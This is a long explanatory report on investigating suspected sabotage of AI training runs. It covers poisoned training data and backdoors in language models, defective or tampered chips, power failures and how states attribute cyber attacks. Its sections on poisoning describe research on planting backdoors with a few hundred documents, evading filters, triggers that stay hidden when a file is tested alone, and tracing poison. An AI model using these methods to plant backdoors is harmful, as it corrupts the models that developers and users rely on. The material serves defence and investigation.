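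The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

Filters offer limited protection against poisoned data. To get 250 poisoned documents past a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of them, an attacker would have to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only about 0.0003 per cent of the training text for a very large model. An insider could also weaken the filter, so they suggest planting known bad samples from time to time to check that the filter still catches them.

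The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not measure how many documents it would take to make a model worse in general, which is what the company with the stalled run needs to know. Their poisoned models behaved normally when the trigger was absent, so this kind of poison would be a poor explanation for the stall and is more of a concern for a run that seems to have gone well.

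They also left open whether such a backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. The evidence since then is mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that the effects of poisoning during pretraining, the first stage, can survive clean post-training. Their poisoned models scored within about a point of clean ones on standard tests, so the scores did not reveal the poisoning. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on people's preferences between answers switched off a backdoor. Researchers had planted it during fine-tuning, an earlier step of post-training that uses a smaller, selected dataset.

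### Why a suspect file can look harmless

An investigator with a suspicious file might train a small model on it and see how the model behaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how this test can wrongly clear the file. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael. It never did so if the prompt contained another name or no name.

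Extra training time does not explain the result. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 per cent. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists change what the model links German with. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, and the model links German with the task, so it doesn't use German when someone asks for a story. The clean lists have the same task without the German influence, so only the name separates the two sets, and the model links German with the name instead.

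In another experiment, they used examples of a model gaming its tests, under an instruction that asked for this behaviour. Adding clean examples raised the rate of broadly harmful answers under that instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent. The effect is not universal, since one of their models learned to answer in German from poisoned lists alone once it had 100,000 of them. Although all the language models were small, a company should still test a suspect file together with the data that surrounded it, by training on that data once with the file and once without it. This takes much more compute than testing the file alone.

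Sabotage is harder to find when an investigator has the model but not the training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 models with backdoors and tried to recover the triggers from the models alone. No method recovered every trigger, and three that search for a trigger by optimising the prompt recovered none. Testing words from a long list worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the correct trigger on the list. A company that deletes its training data to save space may therefore lose its best chance of finding the sabotage.

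### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

Investigators who have the training data can start from a bad answer and search for the examples that led to it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal state when it gives the bad answer with its state on each training example. It also compares how that state would have to change to produce each response, then ranks the training examples by how closely they match.

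They tested the method on fine-tuning sets of 5,000 examples, of which 250 carried a backdoor. At least 99.7 per cent of the 250 top-ranked examples were poisoned, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for older methods and an expected 5 per cent for random selection. But the datasets were small and heavily poisoned, and the investigators already had an example of the bad behaviour. A company dealing with a hidden backdoor may not know which behaviour to look for.

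Results are weaker when the poison and the harm have little in common on the surface. Models fine-tuned on insecure computer code sometimes start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tried to trace such answers back to the code. They scored each training example by comparing the change it would make to the model's weights with the change the harmful answers would make. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5 per cent of the time for one model and 60.4 per cent for another, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

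The method is fast enough for large fine-tuning sets, since it processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight chips. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than speed when poisoned examples are rare. If 250 of a million examples were poisoned, a tracing method that flagged 90 per cent of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would flag 225 poisoned examples and nearly 10,000 clean ones. Only about one in 45 flagged examples would be poisoned. Both rates are invented, and the 90 per cent detection rate is better than Reddy and colleagues' scores suggest. Investigators would need another clue, such as a common source, to narrow the list.

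Tracing harmful behaviour to a training example also doesn't show that anyone intended the harm. Reddy and colleagues found that ordinary, unpoisoned data can push a model towards unsafe behaviour. The data they suspected included arithmetic word problems and records of software tools failing.

### From the changed file to the person

A file whose hash no longer matches, or a second system that gives a different answer, is often good evidence that something changed. It may not show that the change was malicious, because a faulty software build can also make two systems give different answers. An unauthorised edit with no innocent purpose is stronger evidence, and the log may record which account made it. But someone may have stolen that account's password, and an engineer who did make the edit can plausibly call it a mistake, because mistakes cause so many failures in this field.

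If the poisoned data came from the public web, investigators may have no company account to examine. They have a set of pages, perhaps posted under false names, that any developer could have collected, so the intended target may be unclear too. The skill required doesn't narrow the search much, because Pliny the Liberator worked alone and a hobbyist could produce a few hundred documents, as could an intelligence service.

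## How would a faulty batch of chips be traced to tampering?

If engineers repeat part of a stalled run on other machines and get different numbers, they will suspect the chips. Suppose the company tests a batch of 4,000 and finds that 60 sometimes miscalculate. It then has to work out whether the factory made a mistake or somebody tampered with the chips.

### How a chip gives a wrong answer without an error message

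Chips detect many of their own faults. Most data-centre memory, for example, stores extra check bits, known as error-correcting code, that let the hardware detect and repair a flipped bit. The circuits that do the arithmetic have much less protection, so a damaged one can return a wrong number without reporting an error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a paper by Facebook engineers, gives the simple example of a processor that multiplies 2 by 3 and returns 5, with nothing in the error logs.

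Google's engineers reported the same problem that year, calling the faulty processing units on a chip "mercurial cores". According to tianpan.co's *Silent data corruption meets stochastic software* (2026), such a core might be right 99.99 per cent of the time and fail only when it runs a particular instruction on particular numbers at a particular temperature. Google traced corrupted encryption keys and the deletion of live data to these cores.

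Engineers had long expected random bit flips, for instance from cosmic rays, at a rate of about one fault per million devices. Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices and links the increase to the denser silicon in AI chips.

### How often it disturbs AI training

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unexpected stops during a 54-day stretch of Llama 3's training to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated it affected Gemini's training every week or two. In a later and larger Meta training job, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 5.5 per cent of interruptions to numerical errors or silent corruption, and say that such cases often needed manual investigation.

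These counts leave out corruption that nobody noticed. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that checks calculations during training. In 35 million chip-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty chips, and only three caused a visible failure. If the same 10,000 chips had done all that work, it would have taken about five months, and the faulty chips would amount to 1.3 per thousand, close to Meta's figure.

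The effect on the model is harder to predict. Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same model on each of them and on a healthy server. The weights drifted away from the healthy server's, but the loss stayed almost identical. They also fine-tuned an existing model to answer questions, and most of the faulty servers produced models about as good as the healthy server's. But on one server, the loss spiked near the end of one fine-tuning run, and the resulting model scored zero on its question-answering test.

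Chips can be faulty even when the loss curve is smooth. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated faults in two small language models. The most lasting damage came from errors in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model takes into account, yet these errors barely changed the loss when they occurred.

On this evidence, one or two defective chips are unlikely to cause a long stall. Sixty might do more harm, particularly if they all made the same error, because then their mistakes would add up instead of partly cancelling out.

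### Sixty bad chips in 4,000

If 0.1 per cent of chips are normally defective, a batch of 4,000 should contain about four bad ones. Only about one batch in a thousand would have twelve or more by chance, and practically none would have 60. The company can therefore be confident that something is different about a batch with 60 bad chips.

The calculation doesn't show intent, because it assumes that defects in different chips are independent. Chips in a batch often come from the same machines and materials, so one contaminated chemical or badly adjusted machine can spoil dozens of them.

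The company should also check that 0.1 per cent is the right figure for its batch. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked when silent faults first appeared in 23 defective chips from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before installation, while 40 per cent emerged after about a year of use. If the 0.1 per cent counts only chips that failed before installation, a batch that has run for a year should have about 16 bad chips, not four. Standard tests also missed more than 60 per cent of ByteDance's defective chips, so if the 0.1 per cent came from such tests and the company used a thorough one, it should expect at least ten. Neither correction comes close to explaining 60 bad chips, but a batch of the same age that has gone through the same tests would be a much better comparison than a published average.

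### Errors that look deliberate

Investigators can't infer sabotage just because errors depend on particular inputs, because natural faults often depend on inputs too. Fast16 interfered only when a simulated material passed a certain density, but one chip that Zheng and colleagues tested also went wrong only when the numbers it was multiplying fell within certain ranges. Lei and colleagues found another chip that behaved the same way.

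A regular pattern of errors doesn't prove tampering. On one ByteDance chip, the wrong values appeared at even intervals across a large table of results. Lei and colleagues traced them to a single damaged unit that failed only when it carried out one kind of matrix calculation.

Natural faults can even look as if they were deliberately hidden from investigators. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring to two defective chips, the error rates fell, probably because the monitoring changed the timing of the calculations. Lei and colleagues describe another chip that passed every offline test after a restart but failed again a month later.

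It would be more suspicious if the 60 chips all failed in the same way. Natural defects vary widely. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the calculation that had exposed each fault, some chips got it wrong every time and others as rarely as once in a hundred million attempts. In every incident Lei and colleagues observed, the faulty chip did not always fail on the same work. If 60 chips consistently produced the same wrong result for the same calculation, they would almost certainly share a cause.

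Investigators could also compare the batch's errors with errors from simulated faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used three million hours of simulator time to record which wrong values appear when individual circuits in a data-centre chip fail. A pattern of errors that the simulations did not produce would deserve a closer look, although simulations may not include every kind of natural fault.

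Chips wear out at different rates, so 60 that began to fail on the same day would need a common trigger. To test whether the trigger was the date, engineers can also set back the clock on a test machine. If the errors stop, the likely cause is a hidden date check or an ordinary software bug involving dates. If they continue, the engineers should find out what else changed that day, such as a software update, a new kind of job or a broken cooling pump. This test can't rule out sabotage, because a deliberate trigger need not use the clock.

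### Chips from another supplier

The company can buy the same chip model through a different channel and run it in the same servers with the same software. If the new chips fail too, the cause may be a design mistake or a problem with the servers. *SiliFuzz* (2021), a Google paper on testing processors, distinguishes logic bugs, which affect every chip of a given design or revision, from electrical defects, which affect only one or a few chips.

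If replacement chips work properly, the cause lies in the original batch or in something that happened to it on the way. Investigators can best narrow this down by comparing the batch with chips that the same factory made in the same week but shipped to another customer. If those chips are sound, the fault is less likely to have come from the factory, and investigators can concentrate on transport, storage and resale. They may still find fraud rather than sabotage, since a dealer could have sold worn chips, which fail more often, as new.

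This comparison would not reveal a change made to the design before production, because every chip would contain it, including the second supplier's.

### Software that imitates a hardware fault

A chip's firmware is the built-in software that controls it. Engineers can compare the firmware's hash with that of the manufacturer's official version. They should read the firmware directly from storage where they can, because tampered firmware could report a false hash. Even a genuine match doesn't rule out a bug in the official version or sabotage inside the manufacturer. Engineers can also reinstall the official version and test the chip again. If the errors disappear, the physical circuits were probably sound.

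Ordinary software bugs can cause the same confusion. Lei and colleagues' system once raised an alarm that looked like a chip fault but came from a bug in the training software that wrote data to the wrong place in memory.

An attacker can also use software to cause memory errors. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on an Nvidia workstation graphics chip and showed that the flipped bits could make AI models less accurate. Nvidia recommends error-correcting code as the main defence, but *GPUThor* (2026) showed that it does not reliably stop these attacks. Its attack produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier ones on graphics chips.

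An engineer could mistake the result for failing memory. Lei and colleagues found a naturally faulty chip in which error correction missed a single flipped bit. Engineers can tell the two causes apart by moving the chip to a clean machine, where a physical fault should eventually reappear but errors caused by an attacker's program should stop. Some defective chips fail only once in several days, so the engineers have to wait long enough for a fault to recur, and they should run the same job that first exposed the errors.

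### Looking inside the chip

If tampering remains a serious possibility after these tests, a laboratory can photograph the circuits and compare them with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four real chips containing about 3.4 million cells, small groups of transistors that each perform one logical operation. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and imaged the lowest layer with an electron microscope.

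Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one of them secretly changed the design files instead. The others had to find the mismatches between the chips and the files without knowing where to look. They found 37 of the 40 changes but also flagged 517 unaltered cells, about one in 6,600, often because of dust or debris on the samples.

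All three missed changes were on the newest chip tested, from the 28-nanometre generation. Current AI chips are several generations newer and have finer features. The 28-nanometre chip also produced 360 of the false alarms. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms for people to check.

The size of AI chips is a further obstacle. Imaging just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took about 36 hours. A large AI chip covers roughly 800 square millimetres, so one microscope working at that speed would need more than three years. Better equipment could shorten this, and investigators might examine only the part of the chip that makes the errors.

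In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images with a better matching method and found all of the original changes, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. But they also found pairs of cells that do opposite things and look identical in the images. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs. In a digital design for a small processor, they swapped just two cells and switched off its checks on which programs may use protected memory. They did not manufacture this processor, and electrical tests might expose such a swap, but images that show no changes do not prove that nobody tampered with the chip.

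X-rays can show finer detail. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports three-dimensional images of a modern chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, but the researchers had to cut out a sample less than five thousandths of a millimetre across. A related method from the same institute works on flat pieces without such cutting, at a coarser resolution of about 19 nanometres.

A swapped cell would be much stronger evidence of tampering than a high failure rate, because dust can break a connection but doesn't turn one well-formed cell into another. Investigators would still have to make sure they were comparing the chip with the right version of the design, since manufacturers revise chips to fix faults.

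### Who holds the design files

Most companies that design advanced chips don't make them. As Dorschel and colleagues describe, the designer draws up a detailed layout and sends the file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. A victim abroad usually has neither company's files and would have to ask for them.

Both companies have reasons to refuse. The layout is among the designer's most valuable secrets, and admitting that somebody had altered it could drive away customers. Export rules may also prevent the designer from sharing it. If the victim is a Chinese laboratory using American chips, the designer is subject to the laws of the government that the laboratory may suspect. Even if the designer sent a file, the laboratory would have to trust that it was genuine.

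Without the files, the laboratory can compare images of a suspect chip with images of the same model from another source. This could reveal a change made to one batch, but not one made to every chip.

Investigators who have the files may be able to find where the change was introduced. If the foundry's copy contains the altered cell and the designer's does not, somebody changed the file after the designer finished it. That narrows the search but does not identify a government. Dorschel and colleagues point out that the swap could be made by one foundry employee with access to the files, or by an outsider who intercepted the files on their way to the foundry.

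### Two public accusations

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the denials, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further article in 2021, but no one has publicly produced an altered board. Although anonymous sources may have had good reasons not to produce one, independent laboratories could examine a planted chip, so the lack of a board counts against the story more than missing evidence would in a case about deleted software.

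China's accusation against Nvidia in 2025 was vaguer. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia sold to Chinese customers. The summons came about two weeks after the United States allowed sales to resume, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later it also denied that they contain "kill switches", according to Sun (2025), *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of ‘Kill Switches’ in AI Chips*.

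The regulator's notice, which Geopolitechs translated in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, relied on what Americans had said about chips in general. It cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* identifies the lawmakers' proposal as the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location tracking in AI chips under export restrictions. But a bill to add tracking is weak evidence that the H20 already had it.

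Nvidia's denial doesn't settle the question either, because the company wanted to keep its Chinese customers. China had a reason to discourage buyers, since the US commerce secretary had said publicly that Washington wanted the Chinese to stay "addicted" to American technology. A company with 60 chips that reliably miscalculate would start with stronger evidence than either accuser, provided it keeps some intact for others to test.

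## How do investigators tell a sabotaged power supply from an accident?

Investigators have to reconstruct a power failure from records and debris, because they can't repeat it the way engineers can retest a suspect chip. They look for a chain of ordinary faults that would explain the failure, and for signs that somebody interfered.

### What an AI site draws on, and how often it fails

Power reaches a large AI site over high-voltage lines and passes through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Circuit breakers, which are automatic switches, cut off a line or transformer when protection equipment senses a dangerous current or voltage. If grid power fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries, supplies power for a few minutes while generators start. A transfer switch then moves the site from the grid to the generators. The cooling system also needs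 power, and if it stops, the chips soon overheat or shut down.

Some AI sites have little backup. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) of the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, write in *Annual outage analysis 2026* that companies built some large training sites quickly, using designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining, though newer sites tend to be sturdier. They also say that failures at AI training sites are not yet well understood. A shortage of generators and transformers has pushed some data centre owners into buying second-hand or unproven equipment, which may have contributed to several failures.

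The figures for data centres in general are better. In an annual survey by the Uptime Institute (2026), 47 per cent of 715 respondents said their organisation had suffered an outage with some impact in the past three years, down from 74 per cent in 2020. One in ten of those, or about 5 per cent of all respondents, called their worst outage serious or severe. Of the 85 people who answered a question about the main cause of their most recent damaging outage, 56 per cent named power. With so few answers, chance alone could move that figure by about ten points either way. When Donnellan and colleagues asked which parts had failed in major power-related outages, 39 per cent of respondents named the UPS, 34 per cent a transfer switch and 28 per cent a generator.

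A power failure is therefore weak evidence of an attack. But these figures rely on the operators' own diagnoses, so the survey would count well-disguised sabotage of a UPS as an ordinary UPS failure. The figures are also for organisations, some of which run many sites, so they are a poor guide to the risk at any one building.

A neglected backup generator can be broken for months without the operator finding out until the grid fails. The grid and the generator may then seem to have failed on the same night, which can look suspicious even if nobody sabotaged either one.

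### Which records matter

Grid operators continuously record time-stamped measurements of voltage and frequency. Protection equipment logs when each breaker opened and what the equipment had sensed. Control-room computers store alarms and commands, and records of network traffic can show whether a command came from an operator's desk or from outside. Investigators also examine burnt parts and samples of transformer oil.

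Investigators often learn most by comparing the breaker logs with the voltage and current measurements. If a breaker opened just after the voltage passed its limit, it worked correctly, and the investigators should ask why the voltage rose. If it opened while voltage and current were normal, they need to find out whether a faulty sensor, a mistaken operator or an intruder tripped it.

Records from separate organisations are harder to falsify than a single company's records. Several organisations recorded the fire that closed Heathrow airport in March 2025. According to NESO's *North Hyde Review Interim Report* (2025), a transformer at the North Hyde substation in west London disconnected at 23:21 on 20 March. Alarms reached the control centres of both National Grid, which owns the transformer, and NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system. The fire brigade received its first call a minute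 later. A spare transformer took over automatically, but it shared a circuit with the transformer next to the fire. When that transformer disconnected at 23:49, the substation lost all its supplies.

### Explaining the failure without an attacker

Counter-terrorism police made the first assessment of the Heathrow fire. On 25 March, a day before the fire brigade finished its work there, the Metropolitan Police said they had found no evidence that the fire was suspicious. The cause was still unknown when NESO completed its interim report on 6 May.

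NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (30 June 2025) traces the fire to a bushing, an insulated connection that carries high-voltage current into the transformer. Moisture had most likely entered the bushing and caused a short circuit, which ignited the oil. An oil sample in July 2018 had shown so much moisture that, under National Grid's own guidance, the bushing should have been replaced. The company recorded the reading but did not act on it, and in 2022 it postponed basic maintenance on the transformer.

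The old oil sample is persuasive evidence because National Grid recorded it nearly seven years before the fire and because it embarrasses the company that supplied it. Still, NESO says only that moisture was the most likely cause, and a fire that takes almost six days to put out can destroy much of the evidence. A saboteur with access to the maintenance records could also have picked that transformer because it was already faulty, though the police found nothing to suggest this.

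The scale of the damage is weak evidence of intent. Heathrow had three separate supply points, but they were not normally connected to one another, and the airport's plans allowed 10 to 12 hours to reroute power by hand. The grid companies told NESO they had not known how losing one supply point would affect the airport. Anyone looking for a plot might have concluded from the damage that an attacker knew exactly where to strike.

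Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by an Austrian and a Hungarian whose own grids had not been affected. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, which summarises the final findings of March 2026, the collapse was caused by many interacting factors, including poor voltage control, rather than a single broken part.

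Generators help hold down the voltage on a grid by absorbing reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. If a generator doing this disconnects, the voltage rises, and other generators may disconnect to avoid damage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, traces this chain reaction second by second. Spain lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more across five provinces a second later. By 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic defences cut power to customers but could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage.

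The panel also explains why the grid was so fragile. Many solar and wind plants could not respond to changes in voltage, some conventional plants did not control voltage as the rules required, and operators had to manually switch the equipment that absorbs reactive power. Some generators' protection settings also broke the rules.

At 12:03, half an hour before the collapse, power on the Spanish grid began to swing in an unusual way. According to La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report on the causes* (2025), the government's committee linked this to "a specific installation and anomalous behaviour". The operator's countermeasures worked, and the swing mattered mainly because they raised the voltage on an already unstable grid. Investigators could have mistaken the link to one installation for evidence of sabotage there.

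The panel could not determine why some generators tripped before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault recordings, according to a passage quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Some clocks were also too inaccurate to establish the exact order of events. When two large losses come a second apart, a clock that is two seconds slow can make the effect seem to come before the cause.

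Some of those owners may have been reluctant to help. Spain's competition and markets regulator later opened penalty cases against companies in the electricity sector, though it stressed that the cases do not blame the companies for the blackout (CNMC, 2026). The panel's grid records would not reveal whether a saboteur had caused one of the unexplained disconnections, so investigators also needed to search for an intruder.

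### Looking for an intruder

In Spain, more than 75 people in six teams examined the grid operator, regional control centres and power plants, according to La Moncloa. They found no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the blackout, but did find security weaknesses that an attacker might use in future.

El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025* lists the evidence from a separate inquiry into the April 2025 blackout, run by a judge at Spain's National High Court. The military cyber command visited five control centres, and the government's cybersecurity office made twelve visits. Police went through 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and found no mention of an intrusion. The judge closed the case in January 2026.

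Such searches can't prove that nobody got in, but in Spain they support the panel's findings. The panel explained the collapse without an attacker, and several agencies looked for one and found nothing. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* recounts that Red Eléctrica also provisionally ruled out a cyberattack early on, even though an attack would have given the electricity companies an excuse. However, it ruled out human error too.

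The attackers in Ukraine left many traces, in a combination that no ordinary fault produces. On 23 December 2015 they took remote control of computers at three regional electricity companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Some operators watched the attackers move the cursor on their screens. Investigators found malware on the companies' networks and determined that the attackers had overwritten the built-in software of devices that operators needed to close the breakers remotely.

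A second attack, on 17 December 2016, shut down a transmission substation near Kyiv for about an hour. In June 2017 the Slovak security firm ESET and the American firm Dragos published analyses of the malware, Industroyer. It could send commands to circuit breakers in the protocols that grid equipment uses, and at least one copy was set to activate on the day of the blackout. Dragos concluded in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable protection equipment, so that restoring the power might cause physical damage. Investigators recognised the attack within months but needed more than two years to work out its probable aim.

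In both years the attackers used programs that erase computers, as did the attackers who struck Polish energy sites in December 2025. Erasing logs makes an attack harder to reconstruct but easier to recognise, since a power fault does not wipe selected files. These attackers made little effort to imitate an accident. A state hiding a breach of its pledge would probably be more careful. It might avoid malware entirely, for example by hiring an arsonist, who leaves nothing in the network traffic.

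### When the victim controls the evidence

Natanz, the Iranian nuclear plant that Stuxnet had attacked, lost power on 11 April 2021, hours after starting up new centrifuges, according to PBS's *Suspicious blackout strikes Iran’s Natanz nuclear site* (2021). The timing suited an attacker, but it would also fit an accident, because starting new machines puts new demands on a power system.

Iran alleged sabotage before any investigation was published. The head of its atomic energy organisation called the blackout "nuclear terrorism" the same day, and a day later Associated Press' *Iran blames Israel for sabotage at Natanz nuclear site* (2021) reported that the foreign ministry had accused Israel.

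The first public account of how Natanz was attacked was probably wrong. Israeli media reported a cyberattack, without giving sources. Fassihi, Gladstone and Bergman (2021), in *Blackout Hits Iran Nuclear Site in What Appears to Be Israeli Sabotage*, then quoted unnamed intelligence officials who said that an Israeli-orchestrated explosion had destroyed the plant's internal power system. The reported explosion made a purely digital attack less likely. The Iran analyst Ali Vaez, quoted in ASIS International's *Disruption at Iranian Atomic Site Called ‘Nuclear Terrorism’*, thought the attack had probably involved someone getting inside or some other physical component, because Natanz had its own protected power grid with several backups.

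Iran at first announced only a blackout and said that no centrifuges had been damaged, but Iran Times (2021) reports that officials later spoke of replacing damaged ones. A month after the attack, the newspaper still described the official explanations as "vague and imprecise".

The public case for Israeli sabotage therefore rests mostly on anonymous officials. Their account is somewhat credible because it came from American and Israeli intelligence and matched Iran's accusation, and adversaries seldom have the same reasons to lie. But Israel could benefit from a reputation for reaching protected sites, and Iran's officials had a motive to blame an enemy rather than themselves. Israel would neither confirm nor deny a role, according to the same New York Times story. Outsiders cannot check how the power failed without the breaker logs or the debris.

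### Days to respond, months to find out

Governments came under pressure long before investigators had finished. By the morning after the Iberian blackout, Spain's National Security Council had met three times. The judge opened the sabotage inquiry that day because the cause was unknown and cyberterrorism was among the possibilities (Audiencia Nacional, 2025). According to Crónica Económica's *Apagón*, the judge gave the agencies ten days to report on the causes. The government's committee took 49 days and the European panel almost eleven months. In Ukraine, the security service publicly blamed Russia five days after the 2015 attack, months before the detailed technical reports came out.

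Investigators can reach some conclusions reliably sooner than others. London's police could responsibly say within five days that they had found nothing suspicious, because they could say so without knowing why the transformer had failed. Ukraine's investigators could recognise an attack quickly because operators had watched it happen. Concluding that a damaged component failed naturally usually takes much longer, because specialists must examine its remains and search years of maintenance records.

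If an AI company's training site loses power, outsiders can help with only part of the investigation. The grid operator's measurements can show whether the supply was normal up to the site's connection. If it was, the fault is on the site itself, where the company may own every log and burnt part. Other governments would then have to trust the victim's evidence, much as they had to at Natanz. The company can reduce this problem in advance by keeping its clocks accurate and sending copies of its breaker and UPS logs to an outside organisation as it records them. As with suspect chips, it should also keep the damaged equipment, even if that delays the restart.

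## How do states attribute cyber operations to other states?

Suppose the company with the stalled training run finds an unauthorised change on its servers and traces it to a computer in another country. The computer's owner may know nothing about the intrusion. When intruders attacked a Polish energy company in December 2025, they tried to route traffic through a server used by a children's programming school in Vladivostok. According to the security firm ESET, hackers had probably broken into the school's server too. European governments later accused Russia, but the server's location alone would not have been a good reason to do so.

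Identifying the machine used in an attack is only the first step in tracing the attack to a government. Lin points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that "attribution" can mean identifying the machine, the person at the keyboard or the party ultimately responsible, depending on what a decision-maker wants to do. An engineer who wants to block an attack may need to identify only the machine, but a government that wants to know whether a rival broke its pledge needs to identify the responsible party.

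Analysts can usually identify the machines used in an intrusion with more certainty than the government behind it. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, explain that technical traces often show how an intruder got in, but malicious code rarely reveals a motive. They describe attribution as a matter of degree that depends partly on how much effort the victim puts in. Victims tend to investigate in proportion to the damage they can see, so an intrusion that seems harmless may get no serious inquiry. Sabotage that leaves a company's model slightly worse than expected could escape attribution for that reason alone.

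Attribution can begin with a spy's tip or an intercepted message that points to a foreign agency before any engineer has noticed a problem. Analysts then search the victim's network for traces of that agency.

### The evidence and how to fake it

*A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, which the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in 2018, lists the main kinds of evidence as tradecraft (an attacker's usual way of working), infrastructure, malware, intent and reports from outside sources such as security firms. Tradecraft comes first because habits are harder to change than tools. It loses value once it becomes public, since other groups can then copy it.

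Investigators can link operations through their infrastructure, the servers and internet addresses that attackers use, because hackers often reuse it to save money. Investigators may also be able to trace rented servers to registration records. But one group can take over another's infrastructure. In 2019 British and American agencies announced that the Russian group Turla had hijacked Iranian hackers' tools and servers, which made some of Turla's operations look Iranian.

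Shared code is good evidence when few people have access to it. Researchers concluded that the same people wrote Stuxnet and Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared important modules that were not circulating among other programmers. Leaked code is much weaker evidence. NotPetya, destructive malware that hit Ukraine and then companies around the world in 2017, spread partly with an NSA tool that the Shadow Brokers had published, yet the United States and Britain blamed Russia for the attack.

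Working hours and language offer clues to an operator's identity. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in 2014, they noted that the hackers' systems checked for instructions during Shanghai business hours and were off at lunchtime, at night and at weekends. Those hours also fit Perth, Manila and Irkutsk, and a careful attacker can work a different shift. In Poland, intruders connected to a heating plant's controllers on 25 December, an ordinary working day in Russia. But few Polish staff would be at work that day, so an attacker from anywhere might have chosen it. A programmer can fake language just as easily, by changing a computer's settings or planting a few foreign words.

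Sometimes an operator's carelessness connects them to an organisation. Rid and Buchanan recount how a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike investigated a hacker called "cpyy". Registration data led the researcher to a man named Chen Ping, whose online album had a folder of photographs labelled "office". Details in the photographs matched a building in Shanghai that housed a unit of the Chinese army. To fake this evidence, a forger would have had to invent a whole life for Chen and keep it consistent across several websites.

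Evidence about a government's role usually comes from outside the victim's network. In 1998 American investigators discovered that intruders were stealing data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, a campaign they called Moonlight Maze. They supplemented the forensic traces with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan report that these other sources allowed the investigators to attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. According to a 2018 report in the newspaper de Volkskrant, Dutch intelligence later broke into a security camera outside the room where a group of Russian hackers worked and watched them come and go.

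Intercepts and informants can also mislead. An informant may lie for money, and a government can stage a conversation on a telephone line its rival is tapping. But to stage one, the government has to know how its rival is listening, which is much harder than renting a foreign server.

Investigators' expectations can also distort attribution. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who find that local Shia activists attacked the national oil company and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran directed them. A laboratory with one obvious foreign competitor could easily make the same mistake.

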